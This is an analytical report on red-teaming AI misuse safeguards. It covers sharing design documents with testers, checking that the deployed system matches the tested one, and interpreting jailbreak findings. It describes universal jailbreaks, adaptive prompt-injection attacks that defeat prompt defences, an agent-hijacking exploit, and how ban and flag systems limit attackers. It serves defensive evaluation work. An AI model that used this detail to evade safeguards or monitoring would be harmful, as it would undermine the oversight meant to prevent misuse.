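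## Sharing system prompts, design documents and content rules

Testers can learn how much each safeguard layer contributes by switching it off. They still have to infer from the product's behaviour what each layer reads and which rules it enforces, unless the developer gives them the documents that specify this.

### What each document changes

Seeing the system prompt helps testers explain refusals. A model may decline a request because of its training, an instruction in the prompt, or an inability to answer. A tester who finds an instruction about the topic can ask the developer to remove it, then repeat the request. If the model now answers, the instruction caused the refusal, and the model may also answer in other products that give it a different prompt.

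Defences made of instructions also tend to be weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested three published defences that add text to the prompt in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Two of them protect against hidden instructions in material the model reads. Ready-made attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third protects against jailbreaks by users, and adapted attacks beat it at least 96% of the time.

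Architecture documents describe which safeguard layer scans which text. For example, a design document might specify that the input classifier scans a user's messages but not uploaded files. A tester who has read this can check within an hour whether another layer covers the files, which she might never think to do without the document. The product may differ from the intended design, and any mismatch is worth reporting in itself.

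The content rules define what counts as a violation. A tester who has to guess at them may spend days extracting answers that the developer permits on purpose. Having the rules also helps her tell what kind of failure she has found. If a rule prohibits the answer, the safeguards failed to enforce it, and engineers may be able to retrain a classifier. If the answer is plainly dangerous but no rule covers it, the developer has to change the rules before better enforcement can help.

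With a list of known weaknesses, testers can avoid rediscovering the same problems and can check whether repairs hold. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness instead of just patching that exploit. A tester who knew about the repair could try other exploits in the same class.

### Where the documents fall in the disclosure tiers

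Charnock and colleagues' three tiers of disclosure reflect how a company weighs secrecy against assurance. A company chooses minimal disclosure if it puts secrecy first, substantial disclosure if it weighs the two about equally, and comprehensive disclosure if it puts assurance first or can control the risk of leaks. The four documents are spread across the three tiers.

| Document | Question it helps to answer | Place in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues |
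|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Does a refusal come from training or from an instruction? | Minimal, under deployment configurations |
| Architecture | Which layer reads which text? | Substantial, under safety mitigations |
| Content rules | What counts as a violation, and what do the rules leave out? | No entry for detailed rules; acceptable use policies are comprehensive, under internal evaluations |
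| Known weaknesses | What need not be found again? | Minimal, under safety mitigations |

The scheme surprisingly places known vulnerabilities in the minimal tier, although a list of them is among the most useful things an attacker could steal. The wording, "types of incidents tracked and known vulnerabilities", may mean only the types of vulnerability, which would better fit the tier's stated aim of limiting information that could help with bypasses. The placement of thresholds is also ambiguous, since they appear in both the substantial and comprehensive tiers. This is another reason to list the documents by name in the agreement.

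Anthropic and OpenAI both say documents helped government testers. Anthropic writes that its documents helped the testers "target high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI praises AISI for "leveraging system design insights to create attacks", and says AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. As with classifier scores, neither company says how many findings depended on the documents.

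### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers have long considered it normal to give testers the design, even though most attackers will never see it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as "the enemy knows the system being used" (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). Only the key, a value that users can change if it leaks, must stay secret.

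Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models adopted the same rule. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defence that holds against an informed attacker will also hold against an uninformed one, but the reverse doesn't follow. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum. The attacker must know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it, but the weights may stay secret.

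Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This is strong evidence that a defence's resistance to old attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to adapted ones. The study is weaker evidence about the value of design documents, because Nasr and colleagues also used large amounts of computing power and a competition with more than 500 participants. They also tested each defence alone, so the percentages don't apply to a full safeguard stack.

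### Whether a classifier has a key

A developer could object that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes a key, and a classifier doesn't have one. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system, but few parts of a safeguard stack meet both conditions.

A developer can easily change a threshold after a leak, but lowering it blocks more harmless requests. Replacing leaked classifier weights requires retraining, and a new classifier trained on the same examples and rules may well have many of the same blind spots. Attackers may not need the weights, since AISI's automated search defeated two classifiers using only their flags. Content rules are the hardest to replace, because the developer will still want to prohibit the same things.

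Some researchers have tried to build a key into machine-learning defences. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a detector with a changeable key, so that a vendor could sell two versions of a product and an attack developed on one would fail on the other. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to alter each input before the model processes it, but changing the key requires retraining the model. Neither proposal was designed for language model safeguards.

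The objection is right that a classifier has nothing much like a key, but this makes an informed test more important. A bank can change a leaked password that afternoon, while a developer may have to keep using a safeguard stack for months after its design and rules leak. The developer should know beforehand how well the defence would hold in that case.

### Whether secrecy buys time

A developer can also argue that secrecy is useful even if it eventually fails. Hall and colleagues partly agree. If a developer has built the best defences it can, also hiding the design may delay attackers, because they first have to work out how the system operates. But they warn against relying on secrecy as the main protection.

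Delaying attackers is particularly valuable for misuse safeguards because it gives account enforcement more time to act. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) estimates risk partly from how long testers need to get harmful requests answered. On that approach, a breakable defence can be good enough if getting past it takes longer than the attackers of concern are willing to spend. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000. It requires testers to have at least the same affordances (the things they are able to do) as those novices, but not to know everything about the safeguards.

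*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) goes further in criticising the stricter standard, arguing that a defence may be unable, even in theory, to withstand an attacker who knows the classifier, the detector and its threshold while the defender knows nothing about the attacker. Such an attacker resembles an insider, so the review recommends testing the defence together with measures against insiders. Developers therefore have good reason not to treat every informed bypass as a failure of the product, but they can still use informed tests to learn how much easier a leak would make an attack.

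Secrecy may also deter well-intentioned hackers more than malicious ones. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find, while bad ones exploit it and usually gain more. Only closed systems have a cost to examine, and bad hackers are more willing to accept that cost because they expect larger rewards. Each hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill relative to everyone else searching the same system. With enough hackers, a malicious one is therefore more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

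This is a mathematical result that depends on its assumptions, among them that good and bad hackers are equally skilled on average and that at least some good ones can examine open systems for free. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question. Their model compares systems that are open to everyone with systems that are closed to everyone. A developer that gives documents only to vetted testers makes flaws easier to find for people who will report them, while keeping them hard for attackers to find. The argument for keeping documents from the public therefore doesn't rule out sharing them privately, as long as they don't leak.

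### Blind spots and leaks

A developer's content rules and lists of weaknesses can help testers focus, but because they are written around threats the developer has already thought of, they may also lead testers to look in the same places. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, one participant at a large social media platform described a four-person team that works from assigned lists of keywords and said that its discussions didn't go beyond them. This is one person's account of in-house work, so it shows only that the problem can occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that the instructions given to testers can significantly influence their results, including which risks they cover.

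Charnock and colleagues expect the opposite, that outsiders will use internal results and details of safeguards to expose the developer's blind spots. Both effects are plausible. An experienced biologist may see at once what a list of prohibited requests leaves out, while a generalist may just work through the items on it.

The harm from a leak depends on the document. A list of weaknesses is most dangerous before the developer repairs them. Content rules stay useful to attackers for longer, because someone who knows exactly what is prohibited can ask for something just short of it. Hall and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the metrics that AI systems are built to optimise, which people can game once they know them. They know of no good parallel in security, where disclosing a design doesn't normally make the system less useful. Kerckhoffs's principle may therefore apply less well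 to content rules than to architecture.

To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that the results don't depend on, and reserving biological content policies for evaluators with strong security. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the team, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. This also helps a safeguard test, because the rest of the team can keep working without having read the material.

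### Testing uninformed first and informed second

Testers can get most of the benefits of testing with and without internal documents by working in two stages. They start with an ordinary account and no internal documents, and the developer logs their attempts and findings. They then receive the documents and attack the same version of the product for the same number of hours.

If testers find few weaknesses in the first stage, without the documents, and many in the second, with them, the defence relies partly on secrecy, and the developer should guard the documents closely while it repairs the weaknesses. If they find many in both stages, secrecy is providing little protection. Finding few in either stage is the most reassuring result, provided the testers were skilled and had enough time. If the first stage reveals some weaknesses outside the categories in the developer's documents, but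 the second reveals only weaknesses within those categories, the documents have probably narrowed the testers' search.

Testers also improve with practice, so a team may do better in the second stage even if the documents didn't help. A developer can estimate the effect of practice by including a second team that never sees the documents. In an invented example, two teams do equally well in the first stage, then the informed team finds seven new weaknesses in the second stage and the uninformed team finds two. This difference could be due to chance. If the documents made no difference and each of the nine findings was equally likely to come from either team, the informed team would still find seven or more about 9% of the time. A developer would need more teams, or several such tests, to be confident that the documents helped.

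The developer should hand over the list of known weaknesses last, because comparing it with what uninformed testers found gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses nobody has found. Suppose, in another invented example, the developer knows of 20 weaknesses that are still open in the tested version. The testers find 12, of which eight are on the list. They have found eight of the developer's 20, or 40%. If they found the same share of all weaknesses, their 12 would also be 40% of the total, so the total would be

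20 × 12 / 8 = 30.

Suppose a developer has listed 20 weaknesses, and testers who haven't read the list find 12, eight of which are on it. Multiplying 20 by 12 and dividing by eight gives an estimate of 30 weaknesses in total. The developer and the testers together know of 24, which leaves about six undiscovered. If only three of the testers' 12 had been on the list, the estimate would be 80 in total, with 51 undiscovered. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both sides tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method doesn't work if the testers have read the list first.

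No developer or institute appears to have published a test of misuse safeguards with this two-stage design. Anthropic and OpenAI describe giving documents to government testers but don't report results from before and after the testers received them. CAISI's work on the security of ChatGPT Agent had two phases, but in a different order. According to OpenAI, early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released product. The team then found two new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed the resulting attacks within one business day of the report. Because there was no uninformed phase for comparison, it is unclear whether the team would have found the vulnerabilities without early access.

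## Testing unreleased versions and checking that the deployed system is the same

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product, so its findings applied to what customers were using. Other external testers may see only an unreleased version, and someone then has to check whether their results hold for the released product.

### What early testing makes possible

Before release, no customer can exploit a weakness, and the developer can still change the design. Anthropic had CAISI and AISI evaluate several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before deploying them with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A universal jailbreak found by these government testers led the company to restructure its safeguards. A developer can patch a single bypass at almost any time, but a new architecture may require retraining classifiers and measuring false alarms again,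 which is easier before customers depend on the old one. Anthropic reports that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment but doesn't say when they found this jailbreak, so the case doesn't prove that early testing made the repair possible.

Early testing also lets testers and developers work in rounds. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations to follow up on AISI's findings. AISI judged that the full moderation system became substantially stronger over this period.

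CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why testers also need the released product. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. It first thought that OpenAI's security measures made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, it found a way to exploit them by also hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A team with only the early version would have had to guess whether the released protections stopped the attack. OpenAI soon blocked the attack, so the 50% figure is out of date.

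### The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours

The main drawback of early testing is that the tested version may never ship. A well-documented example comes from the 2025 paper in which Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers. The company invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

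However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product. A system that refuses nearly half of all requests will stop many attacks even if it distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic then developed a better method and used it to train two more sets of classifiers, which the table compares with the prototype.

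| | Prototype | Improved classifiers, original rules | Improved classifiers, chemical weapons rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Testing by people | About 4,720 hours | None aimed at this system | None reported |
| Automated testing | 0.5% of a sample of the testers' prompts succeeded | A lower share of the same sample succeeded | Over 95% of 5,681 new jailbreak attempts refused |

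Comparing 44% with 0.38 exaggerates the improvement. The prototype and the chemical weapons classifiers enforce different rules, and 44% is the total refusal rate, while 0.38 is the increase over an unguarded model's refusal rate. The 1.74% figure is a fairer comparison because the classifiers that produced it enforce the original rules, and it is still a 25-fold reduction from 44%.

The improved classifiers may also be stronger, but people had written the sampled prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody had adapted them to the new system. Anthropic acknowledges that the results may therefore not be fully representative. Because the thousands of hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, they provide only indirect evidence about its successors. In the public test of February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers.

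One report from the prototype test also appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the deployment code. The system had sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the text. It was reasonable to set this report aside when judging the classifier, but in a product the same fault would have given customers the harmful text. A comparison between a prototype and the deployed system therefore has to include the code around the classifiers.

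### GPT-5.5 and the configuration AISI could not check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. It got prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguard stack, but in April 2026 "a configuration issue in the version provided" prevented AISI from verifying whether the final configuration worked.

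The Decoder's news article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead attributes the failure to a configuration issue "in the deployed version". If that were right, customers might have been using a product with misconfigured safeguards. If the fault was only in the copy given to AISI, the deployed safeguards may have been working as intended, but AISI couldn't confirm that.

The system card is better evidence on this point than The Decoder's article, a second-hand summary that otherwise gives the same sequence of events. OpenAI supplied the version in question, and "provided" in the system card most naturally means provided to AISI, so the fault was most probably in the copy AISI received.

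In the card, OpenAI also reports that external experts attacked the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns, and that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak they had found. This is further evidence about the repairs, but it covers only attacks that were already known. The card describes AISI's test under a different heading, so it is unclear whether AISI's jailbreak was among those blocked.

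AISI broke a version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the result, so it is unconfirmed whether the changes fixed the jailbreak. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. It updated the card on 24 April, the day after publication, but did not change this passage.

A short check at handover might catch a fault like this. The developer and the tester can each send the same 20 requests, some harmless and some plainly prohibited, to their own copy and compare which ones are blocked. If the tester's copy allows requests that the developer's copy blocks, they can find out why before they lose any testing time.

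The agreement should also reserve a few days for a retest after the developer's last change, because the last repairs before a release are otherwise the most likely to go unchecked. If no time is left before launch, the tester can at least repeat the attack on the public product afterwards.

### What later documents say about the version tested

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 is more specific about what testers attacked. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, through a custom API endpoint that OpenAI says "mirrors product behavior". OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it established this. The endpoint also showed testers the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, so it differed from the product in at least that respect.

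OpenAI revised the safeguards during the test in response to the findings. An attack that failed in the fifth week may therefore have been tried on a different version of the system than one that failed in the first week, and a single total of failed attempts would combine results for several versions.

The card says that OpenAI mitigated "all findings" from the private organisations before launch, but says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. Neither statement establishes that the people who found the weaknesses tried again on the launch version. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more, so it is safer to assume that similar attacks could still succeed at launch, even if the reported ones failed.

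The card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, has a dated change log, which makes it much easier to see what has changed in the card. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because the earlier runs were misconfigured. It also added appendices about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and later about dots, which are always-on agents powered by Astra. But the log's entries are about the card and its evaluations, so a safeguard could have changed without an entry in the log.

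OpenAI also reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods on Astra (regression testing). This helps detect old weaknesses that have returned, but not new ones.

Anthropic has published less about which versions particular testers attacked. In the paper on its newer classifiers, Anthropic thanks AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the system, but the acknowledgement does not specify which version each organisation attacked or whether Anthropic deployed that version.

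### How the tested and deployed systems come to differ

Late patches are the most obvious reason a deployed system might differ from the one tested. A patch aimed at one bypass can also change how the system handles other requests. For example, if a developer retrains a classifier on the attacks that testers reported, the new version might miss a few attacks that the old one caught, and a list of repaired weaknesses would not show these new gaps.

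The app and the API can also have different safeguards. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card to describe safeguards for the API. On the API, OpenAI can target one user of a customer's application if the customer attaches an identifier to each user's traffic. For customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work, OpenAI's arrangements include either preserving content flagged as a severe risk or sharing information about threats. Account enforcement on the API therefore depends partly on the customer, and a test through a ChatGPT account would not cover it.

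The app can also offer options that the API lacks. When GPT-5.6's safeguards interfere with harmless work, ChatGPT and Codex users can retry the prompt on a less capable model. Someone who tests only the main model through the API would not learn whether a blocked request succeeds on the second model, or whether that model's answer is good enough to be dangerous.

Developers sometimes use one product's test results as evidence about another. OpenAI treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but does more computation in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the extra computation could affect how well safeguards work. If a hypothetical model had a 2% chance of producing a prohibited answer on each independent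 attempt, and a product made eight attempts in parallel and used the most detailed answer, the chance of at least one prohibited answer would be 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). An output classifier might still block it, and Pro may combine attempts differently, so only testing Pro itself can show whether the extra computation matters.

Models released together may have different safeguards too. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to Luna, the fastest and cheapest model. OpenAI trained and tuned the classifiers separately for Sol and Terra because internal activations differ between models. A bypass of one model's classifier may therefore fail on the other.

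The same model can have different safeguards for different users. OpenAI's programmes for vetted security professionals and biologists allow them some help that ordinary users cannot get, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the highest-risk help. A cybersecurity expert recruited as a tester may already be enrolled in one of these programmes. If she tests from her usual account, she may report as a bypass something that the developer deliberately lets her do. Whoever arranges the test should therefore check the status of every account before testing starts.

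The deployed system also keeps changing after launch. OpenAI plans to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously and to fix the jailbreaks that people report. It says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. A test of one release may therefore overstate or understate how well the next release's safeguards work.

Such changes are hard to track from published scores. On OpenAI's set of difficult requests involving violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe output 97.9% of the time according to its own system card in April, but 94.0% according to the GPT-5.6 card in July, so its reported failure rate nearly tripled. The scores for three older models were identical in both cards. OpenAI says that comparison scores may come from more recent snapshots of a model and that results vary somewhat between runs, but a reader can't tell whether either explains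 the difference. The scores measure the model without its other safeguards, so they don't establish that the product became less safe.

### Faults that only the whole product has

Some mismatches come from errors in assembling the product, such as the configuration faults that let content bypass moderation in OpenAI's products in 2025. OpenAI improved its configuration in response and described AISI's end-to-end testing as especially beneficial.

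With faults like these, the classifiers may work perfectly on all the text they receive, but some text never reaches them. A laboratory test that feeds text straight to the classifiers would miss the problem, as would a test on a special endpoint if the fault were in the connection between the public app and the classifiers.

The repairs OpenAI made after AISI's reports also suggest that testing the classifiers alone is not enough. Some reports led to engineering fixes in the product, some to fixes in how OpenAI had implemented policy enforcement, and some to further classifier training. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each type of repair.

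### Which results survive a change

A mismatch between the tested and deployed versions affects successful and failed attacks differently. A tester who finds a bypass in a prototype can try it on the deployed product, perhaps in a few minutes, as she would with a score-guided bypass.

She can't carry over a failure to find a bypass in the same way. Suppose she spends 200 hours on a prototype without success, and the developer then replaces the output classifier. Repeating her old attacks would show only that those attacks still fail. To support the claim that the new classifier is as hard to beat, somebody would have to spend about as long attacking it. So the better a result looks for the developer, the more it depends on evidence that the tested and deployed systems match.

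Earlier test results can remain useful after a small change to the system. If the developer only lowers the classifier's blocking threshold, the classifier will still block every text it blocked before. A retrained classifier might let some of those texts through. The developer and the tester can agree in advance which changes require only rerunning old attacks and which require new testing.

### Version records and attestations

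The easiest check is to compare version records. During the test, the developer gives the tester a record with identifiers for the model, each classifier and monitor, the thresholds, the system prompt and the enforcement rules, along with the product and type of account. At launch, the developer and tester compare it with the same record for the deployed system, with each difference explained in a change log.

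A hypothetical entry might read: "12 May: output classifier changed from version 14 to version 15; threshold unchanged at 0.80; applies to the app and the API; reason, repair of two reported bypasses." The tester can see that her results for version 14 need checking and that the repair may have affected other requests. She would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "general safety improvements."

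Developers who don't want to publish thresholds or prompts can instead give the tester a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so the tester can compare the hashes from the test and the launch without reading the files. However, even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was important.

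Version records can also be wrong. Even when the labels are identical, the machines serving customers may not run the listed versions, and some requests may not pass through the listed classifiers. For example, a developer could record a classifier accurately but fail to connect it to one of its apps.

A developer can also provide an attestation, a formal statement that the deployed configuration was the same as the tested one on a given date, apart from listed exceptions. A named person signs it and takes responsibility for the match. The attestation should specify which products and account types it covers and how the signatory checked. "I compared the configuration files for the app and the API on 14 May" is much more useful than "the systems are materially the same", because a reader can see what the check might have missed.

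An attestation makes it riskier for a developer to mislead the tester, particularly if the contract penalizes false statements. It gives less protection against honest mistakes, because the person who signs may not know the statement is wrong. For example, OpenAI presumably wanted AISI to be able to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and its staff had no obvious reason to publish Astra's health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. An attestation also covers only its stated date, so the agreement should require the developer to report relevant later changes.

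### Replaying fixed probes on the live system

A tester can check some of these claims for herself by sending the same set of requests, or probes, to the test system and the live product and comparing the verdicts. In a hypothetical example, she sends 200 probes to both. The systems give the same verdict on 182 of them. The test system alone blocks 16, and the live system alone blocks two.

If the systems were the same, chance variation would be equally likely to produce a difference in either direction. The number blocked only by the live system would then behave like the number of heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to two is

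2 × (1 + 18 + 153) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0013,

where 1, 18 and 153 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads. An exact two-sided *p*-value of about 0.001 is strong evidence that the systems differ, and the live one seems to block less.

The calculation doesn't identify the cause. The live product might have a higher threshold or an older classifier, or the tester's live account might belong to a programme with looser rules. The next step is to give the developer the 18 probes and ask which layer produced each verdict. If all 16 of the missed blocks came from one classifier, the search for the cause becomes much shorter.

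An even split would not prove that the systems match. Suppose each system blocked nine probes that the other allowed. The test above would find nothing unusual, even though a new classifier might have caused the differences. To detect this, the tester can run the probes twice on the test system and count how many verdicts change by chance. If only three change, the 18 differences between the test and live systems would need an explanation.

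Small changes are also easy to miss. Suppose the live system lets through 2% of the probes that the test system blocks and the two otherwise agree. With 200 probes, the tester would expect four differences, all in the same direction, which gives a *p*-value of 0.125. She would need at least six to get below the usual 0.05, and that would happen only about one time in five. With 600 probes, she would get at least six about 98% of the time.

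The choice of probes matters as much as the number. A plainly prohibited request may score 0.99 on a classifier, so the system will block it whether the threshold is 0.80 or 0.95. Requests that scored close to the threshold in the original test are much more likely to reveal a change. The set should also include bypasses that worked earlier in the test, as well as harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which can reveal that the live system has become stricter.

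Replaying bypasses on a live product carries some risk because a successful bypass produces real output. Testers can reduce this risk by using questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves. Anthropic chose such target questions for its prototype test, but testers can't always find harmless questions that the safeguards treat like harmful ones.

The live account can also distort the comparison, because a series of prohibited probes triggers flags and account enforcement may tighten the blocking before the series ends. The tester should send the probes in random order and spread them across several accounts, with the developer's permission. Someone outside the safeguards team should create the accounts.

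Long conversations are harder to replay. If the tester's second message answered something the test model said, it may make no sense after a different reply from the live model. She can let an automated attacker adapt its messages to each system's replies, but the two conversations will then diverge, and she will need many runs to compare success rates.

Regular replays can detect changes after launch, but they also produce false alarms. A tester who repeats the comparison every week and investigates whenever *p* is below 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but she would miss more small changes. She also needs to keep some probes private. If the developer trains its classifiers on the whole set, they will keep blocking those probes even if protection against other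 attacks gets worse.

### Testing which model an API serves

Replaying prohibited requests tests the safeguard stack as a whole. Comparing the spread of answers to a given prompt can help establish which model produces them. Language models choose words partly at random, so each has a characteristic spread. A tester can collect many answers from the tested version and from the live API, then check whether the two spreads match.

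Suppose a tester asks for the name of an animal. The tested model answers "fox" 40% of the time, while the model behind the live API does so 25% of the time. With about 150 answers from each, she would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. In practice she would use many prompts, because she doesn't know in advance which ones will reveal a difference between two models.

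She can also compare whole answers. Software measures how much the two systems' answers differ from each other, relative to how much each system's own answers vary. It then shuffles the labels showing which system gave each answer and measures again, perhaps a thousand times. If the real labels produce a larger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sets of answers probably came from different systems.

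The tester needs to collect the reference answers while she still has access to the tested version, using ordinary, harmless prompts so that the safeguards don't interfere. She must also keep the system prompt and settings the same, because a different system prompt can change the answers even if the model is identical. A technical change, such as storing the model's weights with less precision, can also change them. The test can detect such differences, but it can't show whether they make the product less safe.

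A match also provides no information about the classifiers, because the same model would give the same answers to questions about animals even if its output classifier were disconnected. The method is most useful together with a replay of prohibited probes. If the replay results differ but the model's ordinary answers match, the tester should look first at the other layers.

### Attested hardware

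Some processors can give stronger evidence of which software is running. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded onto it and signs the hash with a key that the chip's owner can't extract. A tester records the signed hash during the test. After launch, she asks a live machine for a new one and includes a random number in her request, so that nobody can answer with an old signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, she has good evidence that the machine loaded the same software.

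She also needs evidence that her answers came from that machine. The usual solution is to tie the encrypted connection to the signed hash, so that only the machine that produced the signature can read her request. For a safeguard stack, the signed software would have to include the classifiers, thresholds and prompts as well as the main model. If the model and the monitor run on different groups of machines, both groups need to provide signatures, as does the software that selects which requests go to the monitor.

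Even then, the match covers only what the chips have measured, which excludes human reviewers and decisions about bans. The software may load different rules for different accounts, so the tester would need the hash to include those rules or would have to check them separately. She also has to trust the chips' manufacturer. Because the hash changes with every update, a developer that patches its safeguards several times a week would need a process for explaining each new value to the tester.

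Attested hardware could have ruled out some explanations for a mismatch like the one AISI encountered with GPT-5.5, but it would not have shown that the safeguards worked, because two machines can run identical software with the same faulty configuration. A developer that can't yet offer signed hashes can still give testers a version record and a dated attestation, and let them rerun their attacks on the live product.

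## Working out what a finding says about real attackers

Even when the tested and deployed systems match, a test result only describes what particular testers managed to do with the access they had. Attackers have different skills, budgets and information, so anyone basing a decision on the result first needs to consider how those differences might change it.

That decision can have major consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak covering a narrow set of cyber requests led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

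### Two opposite errors

In July 2026, two sets of results for GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to conflict. OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks of the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) then reported that FAR.AI had found none in any of the high-risk subjects it tested, including cybersecurity.

Both results can be right. AISI attacked pre-launch versions, and while it worked it could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the content policy and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI also changed the safeguards in response to AISI's reports. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful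 requests in a subject.

Outsiders may not be able to find a bypass that testers found with privileged access, so AISI's result alone does not show that anybody with an account could break the safeguards in an afternoon. Repeating the bypass from an ordinary account shows whether it works there, but not how likely an outsider is to discover it.

Someone who read only FAR.AI's result might make the opposite error of taking a clean result from limited access as proof that the model is safe. The tests accompany a minimum standard for safeguards, and FAR.AI warns that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. The tests did not cover attackers who invent new techniques.

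### What AISI had that attackers lack

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that some of the failures UK AISI found in OpenAI's biological safeguards would be much harder to encounter for malicious users who lack AISI's access and expertise.

The caveat is convenient for OpenAI, but it is also correct. However, it combines two advantages that are not equally hard for an attacker to gain. Hardly anyone outside the company can read the monitor's chain of thought, but some attackers already have the expertise or can recruit people who have it.

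AISI thinks a ban would probably stop someone from developing a universal attack, because it set off many flags towards the end of developing one itself. Outsiders can work out what this protection depends on, but they can't check how strong it is because OpenAI doesn't say how many flags there were or how many hours AISI spent.

### Whether bans would stop an attacker

Suppose, in an invented example, that a tester whose account is exempt from bans sets off 5,000 flags while developing one universal jailbreak. The developer would normally ban an account after 20 flags. An attacker who worked in the same way would use up

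5,000 / 20 = 250 accounts.

One attack could plausibly produce a total of 5,000 flags. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes AISI's testers sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot before it gave them instructions for making a biological weapon. A fully automated search could need many more accounts, since the search AISI described in February 2026 took hundreds of thousands of queries.

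Banning accounts protects the product only about as well as the sign-up checks do, because those checks affect how much an attacker must spend on new accounts. If the attacker can open accounts with disposable email addresses for $2 each, 250 accounts cost $500. If each account requires a fresh identity document and costs $120, they cost $30,000, which is the upper limit on the novice attacker's budget in AISI's example safety case.

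The developer also has to act on the flags. OpenAI suspends or bans accounts in "higher-concern cases". In other cases it may only monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict the most sensitive capabilities or invite the user to apply for a trusted access programme. These milder measures can still slow an attacker down. But if reviews took so long that each account could collect 500 flags before it was banned, the attacker in the example would need only ten accounts.

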